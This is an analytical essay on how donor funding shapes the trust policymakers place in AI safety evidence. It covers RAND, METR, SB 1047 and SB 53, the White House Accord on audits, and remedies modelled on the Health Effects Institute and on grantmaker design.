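The attacks on AI safety groups in September 2026 had organised support of their own. Johnston (2026) used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X for *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an analysis in the newsletter Model Republic. He identified dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks and sorted their posts into nine themes. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left" and criticising the testing group METR. Posts on every theme spiked just after Coxon resigned.

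Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, Leading the Future, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or the podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Johnston concluded that the accusation of running a paid influence campaign applied to the accusers as well as their targets. He also accepted that AI safety groups are well funded and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

Johnston has a stake in the argument, because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He searched for posts that made these attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from people with industry ties. Some of the heaviest posters had no known ties, and a few were on the left and dismissed talk of AI risk as industry hype. One group he names, Innovation Council Action, had shown little sign of influence earlier in the year. Transformer's *What’s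 happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record that the group had spent directly on federal elections, and one of the group's videos had 15 views.

The timing of the posts does not prove coordination either, because a resignation that drew 173 million views could have led dozens of like-minded people to post at once without anyone organising them.

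## Does the funding change which AI safety evidence policymakers use?

Officials keep using donor-funded AI safety evidence and rarely mention the donors when they explain their decisions. The funding causes more trouble when the groups that produce the evidence become candidates to audit AI companies. Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and some White House officials think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies.

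### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The research institute RAND helped write President Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. RAND later found that chatbots were of little help in planning biological attacks. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarises the Politico investigation that brought RAND's role to wide attention.

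More than half of RAND's funding comes from the federal government, according to Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a hostile account of the field. But Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, also gave it about $16 million for AI and related work in 2023. Of this, $10.5 million came in October, the month of the order, for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend as he chose, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. That gift probably came too late to pay for much of the drafting, though the rest of the $16 million may have helped.

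Executive orders don't normally list their sources, so a reader of this one could not have seen RAND's role in it or who funded RAND. Senator Ted Cruz raised both in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" drafts, especially for the section on safety standards and reporting. He also said that the order adopted all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee about six weeks earlier. The match is striking, although the White House could already have settled on some of the same ideas.

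Cruz's letter is the clearest case of a federal legislator using the funding objection against AI safety evidence. He argued that the order protected established AI companies and that RAND had ties to them. He pointed to Open Philanthropy's gifts and to Matheny's role on the trust that oversees Anthropic, and he asked RAND to identify any employees whose pay had come from another organisation. Matheny's role on the trust was the stronger point, because it connected him directly to a company that would have to follow the order. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies, since its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

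Most of the letter was about issues other than RAND's funding. Cruz believed the Biden administration was using AI safety to control speech, so he would probably have opposed the order regardless of who funded RAND. President Donald Trump revoked the order after taking office in 2025, and the change of party explains the revocation better than the letter does.

### A bipartisan complaint about quality

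Leaders of the House Science Committee had questioned outside AI safety research nine months before Cruz wrote. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was setting up the US AI Safety Institute and planned to give research grants through it. On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats wrote to NIST's director and urged care in choosing what to fund (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence*, 2023).

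*Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), a repost of a Politico article, reports that the legislators' letter did not name the groups in line for grants, but two people familiar with the plans said RAND was one of them. In a footnote, the legislators cited a RAND report on AI and biological risk as a troubling example of research that had failed peer review. A RAND spokeswoman replied that they had misrepresented the report and that it had gone through the same quality checks as all of RAND's work, including peer review.

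This complaint was about method, and members of both parties signed it, whereas Cruz signed his letter alone. Two letters are too few to establish a pattern, but a legislator who wants signatures from the other party will probably do better by citing a missing review than a list of donors, which tends to divide people by what they already think of those donors. The 2023 essay on chatbots and biological weapons was also most persuasive where it criticised the experiments.

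### How METR's measurements travel

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, produces some of the most widely used evidence in the field. Its best-known measure is the time horizon. Researchers time skilled people on a set of software tasks, give the same tasks to an AI model, and estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

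METR names more than a dozen donors, including the Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European Union's AI Office. It does not say how much each donor gave, so nobody can calculate a Herfindahl index from the list.

The UK AI Security Institute has used METR's results to check its own. The institute estimates how fast AI's time horizon is growing on hacking tasks, and METR does the same for software work in general. METR's results imply that the horizon for software work has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The institute's estimate of the doubling time before Anthropic's Mythos model stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months, whichever single model the institute leaves out. In the comparison, the institute described METR as a research nonprofit and explained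 what it measures, but did not mention its donors.

The finding also reached governments through the International AI Safety Report, which countries requested at a 2023 summit in Bletchley, England. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, but the experts who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls METR's chart a key reference for the report. He adds that critics have questioned the chart's methodology and that one of its authors has defended that methodology.

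*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, attributed a finding of this kind only to "one study". The study found that the length of tasks AI could complete half the time had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. That length at least tripled in seven months, which means it doubled every 4.4 months or less, consistent with METR's figure. The article described the method and the result but did not name the institution or its funders.

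A minister can therefore rely on METR's work without having heard of METR. This probably helps uptake, because an expert panel that dozens of governments helped convene has more legitimacy than a Californian nonprofit. It also makes shared funding harder to notice. The AI Security Institute supports METR, compares its own results with METR's, and provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A report that only repeats METR's figure adds no new measurement, but the agreement between the institute's results and METR's is still substantial evidence, because the institute ran its own tests on different tasks.

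### What the governors wrote

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, sixteen days after Cruz wrote to RAND. Newsom could therefore have raised the funding objection, but he did not mention donors in his veto message (Newsom, 2024).

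Newsom's main objection was that the bill singled out models by their cost and the computing power used to train them. He wrote that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, while the bill would impose strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large one. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but said any Californian approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". His example of such work was that of the US AI Safety Institute, whose grant plans had worried the House committee.

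The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied in a California State Senate press release that "some of the leading AI minds on the planet" had crafted it, and he rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis. Wiener seems to have counted expert judgement as evidence, while Newsom wanted measurements of what AI systems could do and where they were heading. Newsom may also have doubted the people giving the warnings, but nothing in his message shows it.

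Newsom then turned to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other researchers for a "science-based" analysis of advanced models, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a way to build public trust without holding back innovation. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), Newsom credited the experts he had called on with providing "a roadmap" and said the law built on their report. He again did not discuss anyone's funding.

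Newsom may have accepted the warnings partly because they now came from experts he had picked himself, which would fit Cash and colleagues' account of legitimacy. But SB 53 also asked for less than SB 1047 had, concentrating on transparency and the reporting of serious incidents. Since the evidence and the bill changed together, his signature is not enough to tell which change mattered.

New York's law had a similar history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, after proposing to replace its text with California's. Legislators won back some stronger provisions, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* links the changes to pressure from the technology industry. Hochul's stated reasons were that the law would give the leading technology states a common standard and that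 the federal government had failed to act.

The industry clearly influenced what the RAISE Act required, but there is no sign that it did so by discrediting the donors behind AI safety research. It had simpler arguments, such as the cost of complying with different rules in each state.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has been much ruder about AI safety groups than either governor, yet it has adopted one of their favourite ideas. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president praised it as a way to work with companies instead of regulating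 them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The companies set dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. There is no deadline yet for completing an audit, and the existing deadlines are voluntary.

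The task force's vice chairs include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had called the ideology of effective altruism "dangerous" in September. He could evidently support outside audits, which the movement's members had long wanted, without trusting the movement.

### Incidents, polls and politics

Several explanations for the Accord have nothing to do with who funded AI safety research. The Accord followed the Hugging Face breach, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the company heads' calls to control the pace of development. OpenAI also disclosed six more incidents in mid-September. These events were so close together that nobody can say with confidence which one prompted the White House to act.

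But donor-funded groups were involved in some of these events. METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR when he proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Incidents and company warnings may have created the demand for auditors, but donations had paid for some of the people who could do the work. The MacArthur and Carnegie grants did much the same before the Soviet collapse.

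Public concern gave politicians another reason to act. In the Politico poll mentioned earlier, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence when he described the Accord's layers of auditing, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But a single poll cannot show that concern caused a decision, or explain why the government chose voluntary promises despite such widespread concern.

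New capabilities probably mattered more to an earlier decision, Trump's June 2026 order that the government would review powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* argues that the order follows the same basic logic as the Biden policy he had revoked 17 months earlier. Fortune (2026) reported alongside the news of the order that Anthropic's new model, Mythos, was so powerful that the company had limited it to selected partners such as banks and big technology firms. A draft of the order had given the government 90 days for each review, but the final version allowed 30 after objections from the industry and from David Sacks.

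Government testing gives officials evidence they can cite without having to defend a private donor. Newsom cited the US institute in his veto, and the British institute now publishes its own measurements of many of the dangers that AI safety groups warn about. But these institutes also use outside groups, so public testing may bring donor-funded evidence into policy as well as replace it.

Party partly explains which policymakers used the evidence. Hochul, a Democrat, signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump issued an order meant to curb state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, 2026, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*). But Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed a bill by another Democrat, and Trump, a Republican, revived a safety review that he had abolished. In this small set of cases, party predicts who attacked the donors better than it predicts who eventually used the evidence.

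### Why laws are a poor measure of trust

A decision to adopt a policy says little about whether officials trust the evidence for it. Suppose a legislature would pass an AI safety law 60 percent of the time if its members trusted the research, and 50 percent of the time if they did not, because voters want a law anyway. An observer who starts out evenly divided about whether the members trust the research should become only slightly more confident when the law passes:

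0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.55

The percentages are hypothetical, but the weakness exists whenever officials have other good reasons to act. A veto can be just as uninformative. Newsom rejected SB 1047 even though he agreed that the danger was serious. Trump's officials endorsed outside audits while denouncing many of the people who had argued for them.

Written explanations are better evidence, but officials choose what to put in them. A governor who privately distrusted a billionaire's grantees would have little reason to say so if he could reject their bill for a technical flaw. The veto and signing statements don't mention the funding objection, so it wasn't needed to justify these decisions, but officials may still have considered it.

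More direct evidence comes from *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), which found that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too closely tied to the top AI companies. These officials held a group's connections against it when deciding whom to rely on. Curi does not say how many officials felt this way, and they worried more about ties to companies and to effective altruism than about the number of donors.

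### Can a donor-funded group audit an AI company?

People can use a measurement from a group they don't fully trust, especially if someone else has checked it. An auditor has to see confidential material and tell everyone else whether it is acceptable, so its independence matters much more.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its conclusions. Anthropic is also using the nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

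According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings. The arrangement still goes well beyond METR's early work with AI companies. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it lacked the necessary access and had no right to reveal what it found.

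Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the fullest case against METR and concludes that it is not a meaningful check, partly on funding grounds. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which could be worth millions of dollars. It also received $10 million through a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded, and Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient and RAND intended the money for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

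Foundation for Freedom Online objects to METR's connection with RAND for the opposite reason, that RAND gets so much government money, so no single donor could satisfy both critics.

Gyges's other objections are harder to answer, and all of them would still apply if METR had a hundred small donors. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but banks cannot remove those supervisors.

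Curi also describes a tie between one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI. The investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that he joined after the investigation ended. That answers the charge that he was on the board during the investigation, but a sceptic could still ask whether anyone already expected the appointment then.

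METR replies that it has never accepted money from AI companies, that independent funding lets it choose its own research, and that its reports disclose any conflicts it cannot remove. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said that METR was open to donations from individual AI company employees, as long as the donors were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding. METR has since tightened its rules and now refuses all donations from employees of the leading companies. Others in the field defend the personal ties as unavoidable, since few people outside the companies know how to test advanced models.

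Other evaluators set different limits on funding. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Anthropic employees supplied 32 percent of the group's 2025 revenue and OpenAI employees another 6 percent, all as unrestricted gifts. This disclosure is admirable, and few groups in the fields discussed here have been as exact. But a reader who learns that more than a third of an evaluator's income came from employees of two companies it might evaluate may well trust it less, as respondents did in the survey by Barrios and colleagues.

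Transluce wrote its policy to fit a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the members share donors and former colleagues with the companies they want to assess. He proposes judging them by METR's own test, which asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the result materially less. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) points out that the forum's standard doesn't cover recent jobs at AI companies or pending job offers, and that it allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in those companies.

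The gap concerning donors is the most specific to philanthropy, because an auditor who owns no shares in a client may still depend on a donor who does. The auditor's incentives are even harder to work out if the donor also holds shares in a rival. The concern is much weaker if the donor is a foundation with no such investments.

A commercial auditor such as Accenture, the usual alternative, has a plainer conflict of interest because it depends on fees from the company it examines and may want that company's other business. Donations free METR from that pressure, but it still needs the company's permission to come back. If most of the six companies choose consultancies by 31 December, METR's donors may be part of the reason, but its staff of only 35 may be too.

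## What could make donor-funded evidence easier to trust?

The most promising remedies let a field's opponents check its evidence or help choose who produces it. Adding donors makes grantees safer, but it does less to reassure an official who distrusts all of those donors for the same reason. Even the best remedy may not end a political fight. In 2000, an institute jointly funded by the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers confirmed a disputed study of air pollution, but industry groups were still fighting the resulting rules in 2026.

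### Disclosure and registration

The easiest remedy is to name the funders in every study. Many grantmakers publish their grants only in annual reports or databases, so a legislator reading five studies cannot easily tell that one donor paid for them all. A useful disclosure would include the original donor, any intermediary, whether the donor owns shares in affected companies, and whether it could review the results before publication.

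Disclosure may make readers trust a study less, as it did in the survey by Barrios and colleagues. But those respondents trusted a study more when the company that supplied its data had given up the right to review the paper. A foundation could easily give up the same right in every grant agreement. Whether disclosure would help readers notice a shared donor remains untested.

Registration deals with unreported results. Researchers publish their question and planned analysis before they collect data, then report whatever they find. Published null results also make the positive ones more believable. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) studied 55 large heart disease trials supported by a US government institute. Of those published before 2000, when registration became standard, 57 percent found a benefit, compared with 8 percent afterwards. Other changes may explain part of the drop, such as improvements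 in ordinary treatment, which made it harder for new drugs to show a benefit.

Registration also doesn't affect which researchers a donor picks. Joel Morganroth could have registered and published all of his heart drug trials, and they would still have measured heartbeats instead of deaths. Registration suits experiments better than forecasts, and much of the evidence about catastrophic risks comes from forecasts.

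### Public money and its limits

Government funding avoids the complaint that a billionaire chose which dangers the experts study. It protected the evidence on smoking for decades. But whoever wins the next election controls the budget, as the National Academies discovered in the dispute over their climate chapter.

Wallsten (2026) makes this argument about AI in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million, and within two years the government had renamed it and changed its mission. Wallsten thinks something similar happened to the British institute when it changed its name in 2025. That judgment is too harsh, because the British institute still publishes some of the most useful measurements in the field.

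### The Health Effects Institute

One way to limit the government's control over research is to have the industry it regulates pay half the cost. In the late 1970s, the EPA and the car industry distrusted each other's research on exhaust fumes. A 1977 law then required manufacturers to show that their vehicles did not endanger public health, so the industry had to produce evidence that the regulator was unlikely to believe. Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded both sides to set up an independent body, according to *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000). That body, the Health Effects Institute, opened in 1980 with about $3 million a year from each side. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor, chaired its board.

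Its president described the rules to a House subcommittee (Greenbaum (2012), in *Producing Credible Science for Decisions*):

- **Board.** The head of the EPA and the industry must both accept the directors, none of whom may currently work for a sponsor.
- **Choice of studies.** A research committee runs open competitions and oversees the winners. Researchers must set out their statistical analysis in advance.
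- **Review.** A separate committee, which had no part in the study, examines the full results and publishes a commentary with them. It has a contractual right to the underlying data.
- **Publication.** The institute publishes every result, positive or negative, and takes no position on policy.

The sponsors help set priorities in a plan that the institute renews every five years, but they have no part in selecting, overseeing or reviewing studies (Greenbaum, 2022, *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*). These safeguards can slow the work. A 1993 review by the National Academy of Sciences found that the institute's research was high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness.

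The institute's funding was extremely concentrated by the usual measure. If the vehicle makers count as one donor, two equal shares give a Herfindahl index of 0.50, close to the figure for AI safety philanthropy in 2025. But the two sponsors wanted opposite things, which an index of donors' shares doesn't measure. In Krishna and Morgan's model, advisers are likewise more useful when their biases are opposed, and Guston and colleagues suggest that an organisation like this gets its stability from answering to both sides.

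### Checking the Six Cities study

The institute's best-known work began with a dispute over two studies. Harvard's Six Cities study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years and found that death rates were 26 percent higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. An American Cancer Society study of 552,138 adults found a 17 percent difference between the most and least polluted cities. In 1997 the EPA used both studies to justify new limits on fine particles, which are specks of soot and other pollution small enough to breathe deep into the lungs.

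Harvard would not release the raw data because it had promised participants confidentiality. When the epidemiologist Douglas Dockery went to Washington to explain this to Congress, he met protesters in white lab coats with signs that read "Harvard, release the data!" An industry-backed group had hired them, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds*.

Harvard and the cancer society then asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent check. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how an expert panel held a competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team got access to the confidential data and worked in two stages:

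1. **Replication.** The team audited a sample of the original records and repeated the original calculations. For the Six Cities study, it estimated that the risk of death was 1.28 times as high in the most polluted city, where Harvard had found 1.26. For the larger study it found 1.18, against the original 1.17.
2. **Stress tests.** The team then tried different statistical models and added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity, income and the number of hospital beds. Most made little difference.

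The link between fine particles and deaths did weaken in some of the tests, including when the team added sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, and when it accounted for similarities between neighbouring cities. In the Six Cities data, the link also weakened substantially, but did not disappear, when the team accounted for the general decline in particle levels over time. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. Because the report gave both sides something to use, it was probably more believable than a simple endorsement of Harvard would have been.

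### Did the reanalysis settle the dispute?

The report settled whether Harvard's calculations were correct, but not how clean the air should be. About a week later, a writer disputed the results in a Fox News column and reminded readers that the EPA and the car industry funded the institute.

The argument about secret data also came back. In January 2021 the first Trump administration completed a rule requiring the EPA to give less weight to studies whose data were not public. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Downfall of the “Secret Science” Rule* points out that the rule would have counted against the Six Cities study, whose data outsiders had checked two decades earlier. A federal court threw the rule out on procedural grounds within weeks.

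A writer for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, admitted that the struggle "isn't really about transparency" but about how strict the standards should be. He also objected to the science, noting for instance that the Six Cities study found higher mortality in men but not women, and that the effect vanished among people who had moved away. He cited a survey of 12 experts, some of whom doubted that fine particles caused the deaths. But eight of the 12 thought it at least 95 percent likely that they did, so the survey supports the EPA's position more than his.

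Later research also supported the original finding. A 2017 study of Medicare records, which cover a large share of older Americans, found that fine particles raised death rates even below the legal limit (Harvard Magazine, 2018). In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. Industry groups and a coalition of states sued, and in November 2025 the EPA, by then under the second Trump administration, sided with them against its own rule. A federal appeals court unanimously kept the limit in June 2026 (Vargas, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*). In August the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Chemnick, 2026, *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards*).

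The main arguments in court were whether the EPA had to carry out a full scientific review before changing the limit and whether it had to consider costs. The EPA has also stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of cleaner air when it sets pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). Officials who take that approach do not need to dispute the Six Cities study, because they can accept that soot kills people and still leave the deaths out of the calculation.

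Joint funding protected the institute's research from either sponsor's preferences, but the institute is still vulnerable if a sponsor cuts its funding. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* shows that EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in a year, although EPA contracts for energy research grew. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received, and its remaining net assets would cover less than five months of spending.

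### Could sceptics pay for the checking?

A confirmation is especially persuasive if its funders were hoping for the opposite result. After climate sceptics questioned the world's temperature records, the physicist Richard Muller, who shared some of their doubts, started a new analysis, partly funded by a Koch family foundation. In 2011 his team confirmed the warming that other groups had found. Anthony Watts, a prominent sceptical blogger, had said he would accept whatever the team found, but he rejected the result. Replications like this are more likely to persuade undecided officials than committed opponents.

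The same idea could work for experiments on AI. The critics of the 2023 chatbot studies knew which comparison was missing, and a donor could have paid them to help design the next study. This would take more time than money, since the two sides would have to agree in advance on what would count as a dangerous result.

A joint institute would be harder to copy. A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have an independent nonprofit run a pooled fund for assessing AI systems, so that companies no longer paid their assessors directly. That would remove one conflict of interest, but a fund supported only by AI companies and their early investors would lack the opposing sponsors that helped the Health Effects Institute. A closer equivalent would need a board acceptable to both Coefficient Giving and the investors behind Leading the Future, and those investors have little reason to agree to one now.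 The carmakers joined the Health Effects Institute after Congress made them responsible for proving their products safe, whereas the AI companies' promises to hire auditors are voluntary.

### Two large grantmakers or one?

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, argued in July 2026 that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice as large. On the 2025 figures for AI safety, doubling Coefficient's size would have raised the Herfindahl index of funding concentration from 0.54 to 0.71, while adding a second grantmaker of the same size would have lowered it to 0.36.

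Lewars worries most about grantees' dependence on Coefficient. Many have no one else who could take over as their main funder, so one programme officer's decision can close an organisation. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, which is how self-censorship would start. He also worries about blind spots, because colleagues in one office are less likely to catch each other's mistakes than people in separate organisations. His third concern is that Coefficient is a single point of failure. FTX supplied a fairly small part of the money, but its collapse did great damage, and a scandal or a fall in assets at Coefficient would do much more.

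Lewars might benefit if donors stopped giving their money to the largest grantmakers, because his firm, Ultra Philanthropy, advises donors who give up to nine figures a year, and he manages a small global health fund that he wants to grow. He acknowledges this interest and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. His points about dependence are easy to check against grant records, so readers can discount them less than his view that new grantmakers would do well.

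He also accepts that his plan has drawbacks. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, and a new foundation might hire them away from existing ones. Several funders have to spend time coordinating to avoid paying for the same project twice. If they all hire from the same community, a field could gain funders without gaining a wider range of opinions. A second foundation staffed by effective altruists would do little to reassure a legislator who objects to effective altruism.

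A more theoretical objection is the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take some step alone. If each relies on her own judgement, the group will act too often, because it takes only one person who is too optimistic. Suppose a project would do harm, and each funder has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. If n funders judge independently, the chance that at least one pays for it is:

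1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each funder independently has a 5 percent chance of making a given mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 5 percent with one funder, 23 percent with five and 54 percent with 15. Lewars replies that he expects fewer than 15 large funders, and that a handful who share information can warn each other, whereas a lone funder has no equal to talk it out of a mistake.

The same arithmetic helps good projects. If each funder overlooks a good project half the time, five independent funders will all miss it only about 3 percent of the time. According to the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their case for holding back. Having more funders therefore seems worthwhile for ordinary research, where the worst outcome is usually wasted money. The curse matters more for projects that nobody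 could undo, such as publishing a dangerous method.

### Several judges and one donor

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to get varied judgement without needing many donors. Its method, the S-process (the S stands for simulation), works roughly as follows:

1. Several evaluators, called recommenders, study the applications. For each applicant, a recommender draws a curve that shows how valuable another dollar would be as the grant grows.
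2. The donor draws similar curves for the recommenders, which show how much money to entrust to each.
3. Software simulates the recommenders taking turns to give away small amounts, each to the applicant that she values most at that point.
4. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves. The donor can then adjust the final grants.

The S-process favours applicants whom one recommender loves over those whom all of them mildly like. Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each, and one thinks a group is outstanding while the other two think it is worthless. A committee that averaged their scores would probably reject the group, but under the S-process it could still get up to $100,000. This helps with blind spots, since an unusual project needs only one supporter, but it also recreates the unilateralist's curse inside a single fund, since one recommender's mistake can be enough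 to fund a bad project.

Using recommenders makes the grants somewhat independent of the donor. Jaan Tallinn, who long supplied most of the money, could fund work that he would not have picked himself. But the donor still decides how much to trust each recommender, makes the final decision on grants and can stop giving. If the recommenders already share the donor's view of the danger, their choices produce the same selection effect as choices by the donor's staff. Dustin Moskovitz now supplies nearly half of the fund's main round, so his money reaches grantees through recommenders who do not work for Coefficient. They can consider a group that Coefficient turned down, but both sources of funding would shrink if Moskovitz stopped giving.

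### Money a donor cannot take back

An irrevocable endowment removes the threat that a donor will withdraw funding. Wallsten proposes an AI governance research institute with such an endowment, about 14 scholars and a budget of $12 million a year. If the institute spent 4 percent of its endowment each year, it would need an endowment of $300 million. Coefficient committed more than that in August 2026 alone, so a large donor could afford it.

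Wallsten's main precedent is the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $280 million for the board into a trust and cannot take the money back. Wallsten still considers it a weakness that Meta is the board's only source of money. He also wants the new institute to have its own board and no parent university, because Oxford University closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 even though it still had funding.

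The drawback of an endowment is that it stops the donor from punishing poor work as well as honest findings. Wallsten wants some way to wind the institute down if it stops being useful, but whoever holds that power would have much of the leverage that the endowment was meant to remove. An endowment also spends slowly, which makes little sense to a donor who expects AI to transform the world within a few years. An unconditional five-year grant may be better for that donor, though researchers will again start to worry about offending the donor as the renewal approaches.
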